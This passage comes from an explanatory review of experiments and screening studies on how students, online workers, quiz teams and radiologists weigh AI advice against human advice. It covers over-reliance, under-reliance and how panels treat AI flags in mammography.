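The students' own first estimates scored about 0.71, so all three sources were about equally good. A sensible default is then to average one's own estimate with the advice, giving the advice a weight of 0.5. By this standard, the students gave ChatGPT about 0.09 too much weight and their peers about 0.17 too little, so underweighting their peers was the larger error. If members of a team discount one another in the same way, the team can choose an AI's answer even when no one overrates the AI.

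In further sessions in 2025, the students gave linguists' estimates a weight of 0.55 and ChatGPT's a weight of 0.51. The expert label thus had more influence than the machine label, although the linguists' advice was slightly worse. The linguists, who were not paid for accuracy, scored only 0.69. A forecasting experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) found no clear difference between the weights given to experts and machines. The estimated weights were 0.65 for a company's AI, 0.55 for a personal AI and 0.55 for a human expert, with widely overlapping margins of error.

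People can also rate an AI adviser more highly than a human one without following its advice more. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, had participants discuss a charitable donation with a chatbot, with another person, or not at all. Participants rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but their donations did not differ across the three conditions. But a donation has no correct answer, so people may have had less reason to defer to anybody.

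### Adding a human second opinion

Unlike these experiments, *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) showed people a machine's answer and a human's answer to the same question together, which makes it the closest match to the Santa Barbara finding.

In their first experiment, 428 online participants each judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative. An AI gave an answer for every review and was right on 15. A control group saw only the AI's answers. Three other groups also saw the answers of another worker, who had judged the same reviews earlier without the AI. The researchers chose these workers by how often their answers matched the AI's, which was about 77% of the time for one group, 50% for the next and 30% for the last.

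Participants did not record an answer of their own first, so the researchers could not use the stricter definition of over-reliance. Second opinions reduced over-reliance and increased under-reliance in all three groups. Over-reliance fell most where the peers disagreed most often. With the high-agreement peers, over-reliance fell by 12 percentage points and under-reliance rose by 6.

Appropriate reliance, which Lu and colleagues define as following the AI when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, did not change significantly, because people rejected the AI more often in both cases. Following the AI 12 points less often on the 5 reviews it got wrong added about 0.6 correct answers per person, while rejecting it 6 points more often on the 15 it got right lost about 0.9. At these rates, second opinions would raise accuracy only if the AI were right less than about 66% of the time.

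Disagreement from peers made participants much less likely to follow the AI, but it did not help them tell when the AI had made a mistake. The effect was nearly the same whether the AI was right or wrong. Lu and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the individual decisions. It implies that, in the high-agreement group, a disagreeing peer cut a typical participant's chance of following the AI from 87% to 67% when the AI was right, and from 79% to 55% when it was wrong. In both cases the odds of following it fell to about a third of what they had been.

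Part of the reason is that the dissent contained little information. The peers' rates of disagreement show how likely the AI was to be wrong when a peer contradicted it. Without a second opinion, the AI had a 25% chance of being wrong.

| Peers | Disagreed when the AI was right | Disagreed when the AI was wrong | Chance that the AI was wrong after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| High agreement | 18% | 40% | 43% |
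| Medium agreement | 49% | 53% | 27% |
| Low agreement | 69% | 73% | 26% |

Even when a high-agreement peer disagreed with the AI, the AI was more likely to be right than wrong. The other peers' objections were almost useless, and the low-agreement peers were right on only 42% of the reviews, which is worse than chance. Participants did not know any of this. A team of competent people would raise better objections, and the experiment can't show how well participants would have used them.

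Participants could have judged each disagreement by reading the review, but most can't have read carefully. The median participant spent 176 seconds on the whole experiment, less than nine seconds per review, and each review was about 290 words long. People who skim form little opinion of their own to compare with either source's advice. The result may apply more to hurried online work than to a quiz team whose members have already thought about the question.

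The second experiment, with 516 participants, tested whether it mattered who disagreed. Some participants believed the second opinion came from another worker, and others believed it came from a second AI. The stated source made no significant difference. Over-reliance again fell in most conditions, but under-reliance rose in all of them. In two of the four conditions with second opinions, people were significantly less accurate than the control group.

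### Second opinions on request

People might benefit more from a second opinion if they asked for one only when they doubted the AI, so the third experiment made it optional. The 336 participants did the same task, and those outside the control group could click a button to see a peer's answer. Most never clicked it, and only 31 people in the high-agreement condition and 44 in the low-agreement condition did. Across all participants, under-reliance still rose and over-reliance did not fall significantly.

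Results were better among the 31 who asked for high-agreement opinions. Lu and colleagues compared them with control-group members of similar backgrounds. Over-reliance was 47% among those who asked and 61% among their matches, and under-reliance was not significantly higher among those who asked. Accuracy was 73% for those who asked and 69% for their matches, a difference that could easily be chance. Those who asked for low-agreement opinions showed the earlier pattern of less over-reliance and more under-reliance.

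Lu and colleagues suggest that requests work because people ask more often when the AI is wrong, but the difference was small. The high-agreement group asked on 51% of the reviews the AI got wrong and 47% of those it got right. The peers' accuracy probably mattered more, since the high-agreement peers were right on 72% of the reviews. People who choose to ask may also be more careful than people who don't, and matching the two groups by education or age can't remove that difference.

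### Counting machines that agree

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, gave 260 people in Japan advice from one, three or five AIs. Each participant made 50 yes-or-no predictions about people's incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, or whether speed daters would want to meet their partners again. They answered, read each AI's answer with a short explanation, and then answered again. Each AI was right in exactly 70% of cases.

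Advice from three AIs led to more accurate final answers than advice from one on the income task (73.7% against 70.6%) and the dating task, but not on the reoffending task. Advice from five AIs did not do significantly better than advice from one on any task.

The results also show how people count the AIs' votes. If the AIs made their mistakes independently, a dissenting vote would cancel one vote on the other side. A three-to-two majority would then be as strong evidence as a single AI's vote, and a four-to-one majority as strong as three votes to none. The last three columns show how often people who had disagreed with the majority switched to its answer.

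| Panel | Chance that the majority is right, if errors are independent | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One AI | 70% | 54% | 33% | 43% |
| Two against one | 70% | 44% | 28% | 35% |
| Three against two | 70% | 30% | 21% | 28% |
| All three agree | 93% | 84% | 56% | 63% |
| Four against one | 93% | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| All five agree | 99% | 88% | 67% | 65% |

People switched less often whenever a panel member dissented, even where the votes should have balanced out. They seem to have reacted to the disagreement itself as well as to the margin of the vote. Some of this caution may have been justified if the AIs tended to split on cases where the majority was less reliable. However, all the AIs had learned from the same 500 cases, so they probably shared some errors, and their unanimity was weaker evidence than the table suggests.

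On the income task, participants kept 49% of their initially correct answers when a single AI disagreed, but only 21% when three AIs all gave the wrong answer. When one of the three dissented, they kept 60%. The task had only two possible answers, so the dissenting AI always agreed with the participant. On a quiz with four options, a dissenting AI might choose a different wrong answer, which would not support a team member who was right.

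Tsuchiya and Baba tested another 88 people with panels of three AIs that had human faces, names and a conversational style. These human features did not significantly change accuracy or reliance. As in Lu and colleagues' second experiment, which answers agreed mattered more than how human the source seemed.

### Judging before seeing the AI

In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested whether answering before seeing an AI's answer protects people's final decisions from its influence. In their first experiment, 150 people in Spain read witness statements in three criminal cases and rated each defendant's probability of guilt as high, medium or low. They also saw a rating, supposedly from an AI, that matched the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third.

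One group judged each case and then saw the AI's rating, which they could confirm or modify. The other group first confirmed or modified the AI's rating, then gave their own judgment with the rating no longer on the screen. The figures below are for the third case.

| | Judged first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Right in their own judgment | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| Right when confirming or modifying the AI's rating | 43.2% | 34.2% |

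People who had not yet seen the wrong rating were far more likely to judge the case correctly than those who had (first row). Their advantage shrank once they saw it (second row), and the remaining gap between the groups was not statistically significant.

Few people adopted the AI's verdict. In the group that judged first, 49 of 74 people were right before they saw the AI's rating. Afterwards, 32 were right, 10 gave the AI's rating, and 32 chose "medium". The AI's mistake mostly made people unsure, so counting only those who copied it would miss most of the damage. A quiz team can't submit "medium", so similar doubt might lead it either to keep its answer or to give it up.

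The second experiment had 260 participants and nine cases, with clearer statements than before. The AI's rating was wrong in three of the cases. People now gave their own judgments on a scale from 0 to 100. When the statements pointed to innocence, people who judged before seeing the wrong rating put the probability of guilt at 18 on average, and those who judged after seeing it put it at 28. When the statements pointed to guilt, the figures were 80 and 71. But the two groups did similarly poorly when they confirmed or modified the AI's ratings. Of those who judged first, 31.3% got all three cases right, compared with 29.5% of the others.

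Judging first may also make people less accurate when the AI is right. In the first experiment, 63% of the people who saw the AI first judged both of the other cases correctly, compared with 35% of those who judged without it. The second experiment found no significant difference of this kind.

Earlier studies found that answering before seeing the AI's advice did more to improve the final decision. Agudo and colleagues describe work by Green and Chen on risk assessments for defendants, in which people were most accurate when they made a prediction both before and after seeing the algorithm's. They also cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues on choosing healthier meals, in which people who answered first followed wrong AI advice less often, though they still sometimes followed it. Answering first may have helped less in the Spanish experiments because participants finished by editing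 the AI's rating instead of returning to their own.

People may not hold on to a confident answer even if they state it before seeing an AI's answer. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, 377 people each looked at 160 photographs and estimated how likely it was that the person shown was over 21. An AI then answered "more likely over 21" or "more likely under 21", and they could revise their estimate. They revised it most when the AI contradicted a strongly held belief, whereas Bayes' rule usually implies that they should revise it less in that case. If an AI is right 80% of the time and answers "over 21", someone who was at 50% should move up 30 points to 80%, but someone who was at 5% should move up only 12 points to about 17%.

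Committing to an answer first does preserve a record of what people thought before the AI could influence them, so someone else can compare their answer with the AI's. Agudo and colleagues propose that a person should judge first, the AI should give a second opinion, and a separate auditor or committee should settle any disagreement, but they did not test this arrangement. The Santa Barbara teams also had every member's initial answer on record, but the same four people, rather than a separate auditor, then decided what to do with the agent's answer.

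## Studies of experts: a quiz tournament and breast-cancer screening

Most participants in the experiments described so far were students or online workers with little experience of the task. Experts might cope better with a wrong AI answer, since they know more correct answers and have a clearer sense of when they know something. Experienced quiz players did so in a recent tournament. The evidence is more mixed for radiologists reading mammograms, the X-ray images used to screen for breast cancer. Radiologists working alone often followed wrong suggestions, but panels of radiologists dismissed an AI's warnings more readily than a colleague's.

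### Quiz players who answered first

*AI, Take the Wheel* reports on two tournaments, one in person and one online, in which nine teams of up to three people played 24 matches. The 23 players averaged 3.2 years of competitive experience, and several had appeared on national game shows. Each team drafted two AI agents from a pool of 16, which entrants in an open competition had built from language models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agents' accuracy ranged from 30% to 80%.

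The evidence on wrong AI answers comes from 1,440 decisions on bonus questions. The players first discussed each question and agreed on an answer. They then saw an answer from each of their two AIs, with a confidence score and a short explanation. They could keep their own answer, take one of the AIs' answers or think of a new one.

Teams were right 42.8% of the time before they saw the AIs' answers and 81.7% afterwards. Picking one of the two AIs at random would have given 59.4%, and always picking the better of the two, 77.6%. The teams did this well partly because the question writers had tried to write questions on which people and AIs would have different weaknesses.

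### The cases behind the low error rates

The teams gave up a correct answer for a wrong AI answer in 1.7% of cases and failed to adopt a correct AI answer in 3.9%.

| Team's first answer | What the AIs answered | Cases | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | At least one AI agreed with the team | 604 | 3 correct answers given up (0.5%) |
| Correct | Neither AI agreed with the team | 62 | 8 correct answers given up (12.9%) |
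| Wrong | One AI shared the mistake and the other was right | 31 | 20 correct AI answers missed (64.5%) |
| Wrong | Neither AI shared the mistake | 967 | 19 correct AI answers missed (2.0%) |

The 1.7% is so low partly because the AIs seldom disagreed with a correct team. In at least 359 of the 666 cases in the first two rows, both AIs gave the same answer as the team, so the team had no wrong AI answer to weigh. The Santa Barbara teams consulted a single agent, so their situation is closest to the 62 cases in which no AI gave the correct answer. The quiz teams gave up the correct answer in 8 of them. They still did better than people in Tsuchiya and Baba's income task, who gave up about half of their correct answers when a single AI disagreed.

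According to the paper's text, the loss is over 10% when both AIs agree on a wrong answer, but its table contradicts this. The two AIs agreed with each other in 421 of the cases where the team was right, and the teams gave up none of those correct answers. All 8 losses in the second row must therefore have come from cases where the AIs gave different wrong answers.

These rates are also approximate because the cases in the table add up to 1,664, more than the 1,440 decisions, and the paper does not explain the difference. Many of the 998 wrong answers seem to come from questions that neither AI got right, so 3.9% understates how often teams missed a correct AI answer. When a correct AI answer was available, teams adopted it 94.4% of the time.

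The study also counts only the answer the team agreed on. If one player knew the answer but the others talked them out of it before the AIs' answers appeared, the team counts as wrong from the start. The Santa Barbara finding concerns correct answers held by individual members, and the tournament can't show how often teams rejected those answers.

### Was it a mistake to trust the AI that agreed?

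The researchers attribute the 64.5% in the third row to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that supports what one already believes. But a team usually has good reason to keep an answer that one of two AIs supports. When the team was right, at least one AI agreed with it in 604 cases and both did in at most 421, so exactly one did in at least 183. In another 31 cases, one AI agreed with a team that was wrong and the other AI was right. Across these two groups, a team that always kept its answer would have been right at least 85% of the time.

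The players also seem to have had a good sense of what they knew. A study author with trivia tournament experience watched the recordings and judged how confident each team was. Teams were confident in 632 of their 666 correct first answers but in only 178 of the 998 wrong ones.

Even so, confident answers that neither AI shared were wrong more often than right, by 157 cases to 56. The teams gave up only 5 of the 56 correct answers, and they missed a correct AI answer in only 13 of the 157 cases where the confident answer was wrong. Confidence and lack of AI support were the same in both groups, so the players probably used their knowledge of the subject to judge the competing answers.

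### What the players went by

The same author noted why teams changed their answers. The paper analyses 682 changes in which the team had a real choice and at least one correct answer was available. In 55% of them, the team took an answer that both AIs had given. The table covers the other 307.

| Reason for the choice | Share of the 307 | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| The players' own knowledge | 75.2% | 90.9% |
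| An AI's explanation | 9.8% | 83.3% |
| No clear reason | 7.2% | 50.0% |
| An AI's reputation | 4.2% | 69.2% |
| An AI's confidence score | 3.6% | 54.5% |

Answers on which both AIs agreed were always right, but that figure is misleading because the analysis leaves out questions that the team and both AIs all got wrong. Those are the questions where a shared AI mistake would have misled the team without anyone noticing.

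The result for confidence scores comes from only about 11 decisions, 6 of them correct. Still, there is a clear reason the scores would be of little use when the AIs disagreed. Different people had built the agents, and each agent produced scores in its own way, so 90% from one did not mean the same as 90% from another. One question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. An agent called RodeRunner answered carbon with 93% confidence, and another, Magicarp, answered nitrogen with 87%. The players had already given the correct answer, nitrogen, and they kept it.

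Explanations that cited specific clues from the question made teams 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer. In one case, the agent Magicarp agreed with the players and gave 95% confidence, while another agent gave a different answer with 80% confidence. A player trusted the second agent's citation more because it drew on the wording of the question, and the team switched to the correct answer. But players also favoured explanations that contained quotations or repeated words from the question. Whether an explanation showed an understanding of the question, as rated by a language model, was a better sign that the answer was correct.

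### Learning which AI to trust

The tournament provides a comparison that Ye and colleagues did not report, between how teams valued their AIs and how well the AIs performed. Teams knew the agents only by nickname and received no record of their accuracy. Yet their draft order matched the agents' performance fairly well, with a correlation of 0.76 in the in-person tournament and 0.57 online. Each correlation is based on only eight agents, and the online one could be due to chance.

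Teams also had to judge the agents in another part of the game, where players and AIs raced to answer first. A wrong answer could lose the team 5 points and shut all its members out of the question, so teams could mute an AI. One agent answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence when the answer was Christ, and its team immediately asked to mute it. The researchers estimated that eight of the nine teams gained points by muting, although 73% of the mutings came later than was ideal in hindsight.

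Teams seem to have improved with practice at choosing between AIs that disagreed. The share of these choices they got right rose from 27.1%, which is worse than a coin toss, to 75.0% over the tournament. However, the paper also gives an average of 83.3% for choosing the right AI when the players did not know the answer. Because that average is higher than both figures, the rise probably describes only some of the questions, perhaps the hardest. The conference version of *AI, Take the Wheel* gives the final figure as 87.5%. Some of the improvement may also come from better teams or easier topics, since weaker teams did not reach the later rounds, which were playoffs, and each round had a different theme.

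Being good at quizzes did not make a team good at using AI. One of the strongest teams rejected too much correct advice, and one of the weakest accepted too much wrong advice. Teams of middling strength best balanced these two errors.

### Why the quiz teams may have done better

The tournament differed from the Santa Barbara experiment in at least six ways that could explain the better result:

- The players were experienced, and most of their correct answers were ones they felt sure of.
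- The whole team agreed on an answer before it saw the AIs'.
- Teams saw two AI answers, so a correct team usually had at least one AI on its side.
- The AIs gave explanations, which the players could check against what they knew.
- Advice was free and came with every bonus question, so players saw many more answers from each AI.
- Questions had no list of options. Two sources that choose from four options will sometimes pick the same wrong one by chance, but this is much less likely when they can answer anything.

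All six changed together, and the tournament had no comparison group, so the study cannot show which of them mattered.

Both sets of teams tended to rely on AI when they were unsure. When the quiz players had no answer or were unsure of theirs, which was about half the time, they adopted an AI's answer in 96.3% of cases. The AI was right in 73.4% of these. The Santa Barbara teams consulted an agent mainly when they were unsure, and usually submitted its answer. The experts may simply have been sure of their answers more often.

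### Radiologists who saw a wrong suggestion

Expertise gave less protection in an experiment from *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023). Twenty-seven radiologists each rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide on next steps. They saw a suggested rating for every mammogram, supposedly from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

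| Experience | Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Great | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced group had practised for more than 15 years on average, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). This group resisted wrong suggestions about twice as often as the others, but it had only five members.

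The drop does not show how many correct ratings the radiologists lost, because they never rated the mammograms without a suggestion. They might have misread some of the 12 mammograms anyway, and correct suggestions probably raised their accuracy on the rest. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that clinical systems make far fewer than 12 errors in 40, and that the ratings did not affect any patients.

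Each radiologist also worked without a human colleague, so the experiment cannot show how radiologists would have weighed a correct colleague's opinion against the AI's. It also doesn't show that attributing the advice to an AI made a difference. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes another experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice from either a supposed AI or a supposed human expert, and it harmed their diagnoses to a similar extent in both cases.

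An AI can also mislead experts by failing to flag a problem. In an eye-tracking study that the same review covers, ten British screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors.

### Panels that settle disagreements

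Many European screening programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram separately. If one or both see something suspicious, a panel usually decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. Some programmes have added an AI as another reader, so researchers can compare how panels treat warnings from an AI and from a radiologist.

In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD trial, two radiologists and an AI each read the mammograms of 54,991 women. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, found that panels recalled 14.2% of the women whom only one radiologist had flagged, but 4.6% of those whom only the AI had flagged. Of the 263 women recalled after a single radiologist's flag, 9 had cancer, compared with 19 of the 86 recalled after a flag from the AI alone.

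The contrast was even sharper when two of the three readers agreed. When both radiologists flagged a mammogram and the AI did not, the panel recalled 57.2% of the women, and 2.5% of those recalled had cancer. When the AI and one radiologist flagged it, the panel recalled 38.6%, and 25% of those recalled had cancer. Two radiologists have similar training and look for similar signs, so they probably share more false alarms with each other than either does with an AI. Agreement between a radiologist and an AI may therefore be stronger evidence of cancer than agreement between two radiologists, even if a panel treats it as weaker.

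Figures from a German study follow the Swedish pattern once the radiologists' recalls are limited to women whom the AI had not flagged. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, added an AI to the two usual readers for 15,356 women. The extra recalls from the AI alone had a lower cancer rate (6.7%) than recalls under ordinary double reading (15.2%), but the ordinary recalls include women whom the AI had also flagged.

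| Who flagged the mammogram | Sweden: women recalled | Sweden: cancers found | Germany: women recalled | Germany: cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One or both radiologists, not the AI | 623 of 2,487 (25%) | 18 (2.9% of recalls) | 414 of 1,041 (40%) | 13 (3.1% of recalls) |
| The AI only | 86 of 1,886 (5%) | 19 (22%) | 149 of 861 (17%) | 10 (6.7%) |
| The AI and at least one radiologist | 644 of 1,116 (58%) | 198 (31%) | 275 of 362 (76%) | 92 (33%) |

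In both countries, panels were much less likely to recall a woman when only the AI had flagged her than when only the radiologists had, but they found more cancers per recall in the AI-only cases. The German difference in cancers per recall is based on only 23 cancers and could be due to chance.

Two other programmes produced similar figures, although individual radiologists made some of the decisions. In the German screening described in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025), an AI alerted radiologists to 2,233 suspicious examinations. They accepted 1,077 of the alerts, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. They also sent a panel 8,032 examinations that the AI had classed as normal, which led to 1,905 recalls and only 20 cancer diagnoses. In *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading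 to improve early detection* (2023), an AI picked out about 2,600 cases for an additional human review. The reviewers recalled 70 more women, 24 of whom had cancer.

### Whether the panels were wrong to overrule the AI

A high cancer rate among the women a panel recalls does not prove that it should have recalled more. Suppose an AI flags 1,000 mammograms, of which 20 show an obvious tumour and 980 show nothing unusual. A panel that recalls only the 20 will find cancer nearly every time and will have good reason to dismiss the rest. Dembrower and colleagues acknowledge a similar possibility. *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, AuntMinnie's news report on the study, quotes them as saying that the AI may respond to signs that are "less obvious for a radiologist", in which case mistrust need not be why panels dismiss its flags.

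To find out, researchers have to know what happened to the women the panels dismissed. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) used old mammograms from 45,602 women in London whose health records covered the next 39 months, and replaced the second human reader with an AI. Pairs of experienced readers then settled the cases that needed a decision. There were 5,283 of these with the AI as second reader and 3,449 with the original two human readers. The pairs could see the AI's markings.

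Before the pairs decided, the AI and the first human reader had between them flagged about 33% of the cancers that came to light only after the screening, compared with 14% for two human readers. After the pairs decided, the figures fell to 8% and 6%. Most of the AI's advantage disappeared when people weighed its opinion.

Overall, the pairs overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer or later developed it and 2,307 who did not, so they were right to overrule it 96% of the time. Recalling all these women would have meant about 25 needless recalls for every woman with cancer. Further tests might still have missed some of the cancers, since 80 of the 93 were found only later.

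The pairs could not have learned much from some of the AI's correct warnings. Other experts had marked the site of the cancer for 84 of the 93 women, and in 36 cases the AI had pointed to the wrong place. Readers who looked there and saw nothing suspicious were judging the evidence correctly. In another 20 cases, the AI had marked the cancer but also marked healthy areas. The readers often also had earlier mammograms, which the AI did not use, and an unchanged spot may have reassured them.

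But they do not seem to have been able to tell the AI's early warnings from its false alarms. With the AI as second reader, about 25% of the flags on later-appearing cancers were upheld, as were 27% of the flags on healthy women. With two human readers, about 40% of each were upheld, so the process rejected a larger share of flags when one reader was an AI, whether or not there was a cancer. The comparison is imperfect because one of the two centres recalled women without further discussion when both readers had flagged them.

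The evidence suggests panels gave the AI too little weight compared with radiologists. They accepted a cancer rate of about 3% among women whom only radiologists had flagged, while 3.9% of the women whose AI warnings the London pairs dismissed had cancer or later developed it. The two rates are not strictly comparable because the London figure includes cancers that appeared years later, so it remains uncertain how many cancers panels could catch in time by trusting the AI more.

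Long experience of false alarms may explain the panels' caution. In Sweden, about 1% of flags raised only by the AI led to a confirmed cancer. The rate was even lower, about 0.5%, for flags raised by just one radiologist, but panels recalled those women three times as often as women flagged only by the AI.

### When the first opinion comes from an AI or a colleague

Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, came closer to directly comparing wrong answers from an AI with wrong answers from people. Four radiologists reviewed mammograms from 220 women after a first reader had marked anything suspicious. The first reader, assigned at random, was an AI for half the cases and one of five other radiologists for the rest. The researchers also chose at random whether to reveal which it was. All marks looked the same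 on the screen.

The odds that the second reader would correct a wrong first opinion were about twice as high when the opinion came from the AI. Automation bias would have the opposite effect. Telling second readers whether the first reader was a human or an AI raised the share of errors they corrected from 13.6% to 19.1%.

The second readers' scrutiny led them to dismiss 13 correct flags from the AI but, judging by the paper's totals, none from a human. Final decisions were also less accurate after an AI's first reading (80.8%) than after a radiologist's (85.0%), because the AI raised more false alarms than the second readers could correct.

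The AI's mistakes may have been easier to spot. Second readers rejected 63% of its false alarms about large, harmless calcium deposits, which are familiar to radiologists, but only 21% of those about harmless masses. A fairer comparison would show second readers the same mistakes, sometimes labeled as the AI's and sometimes as a human's.
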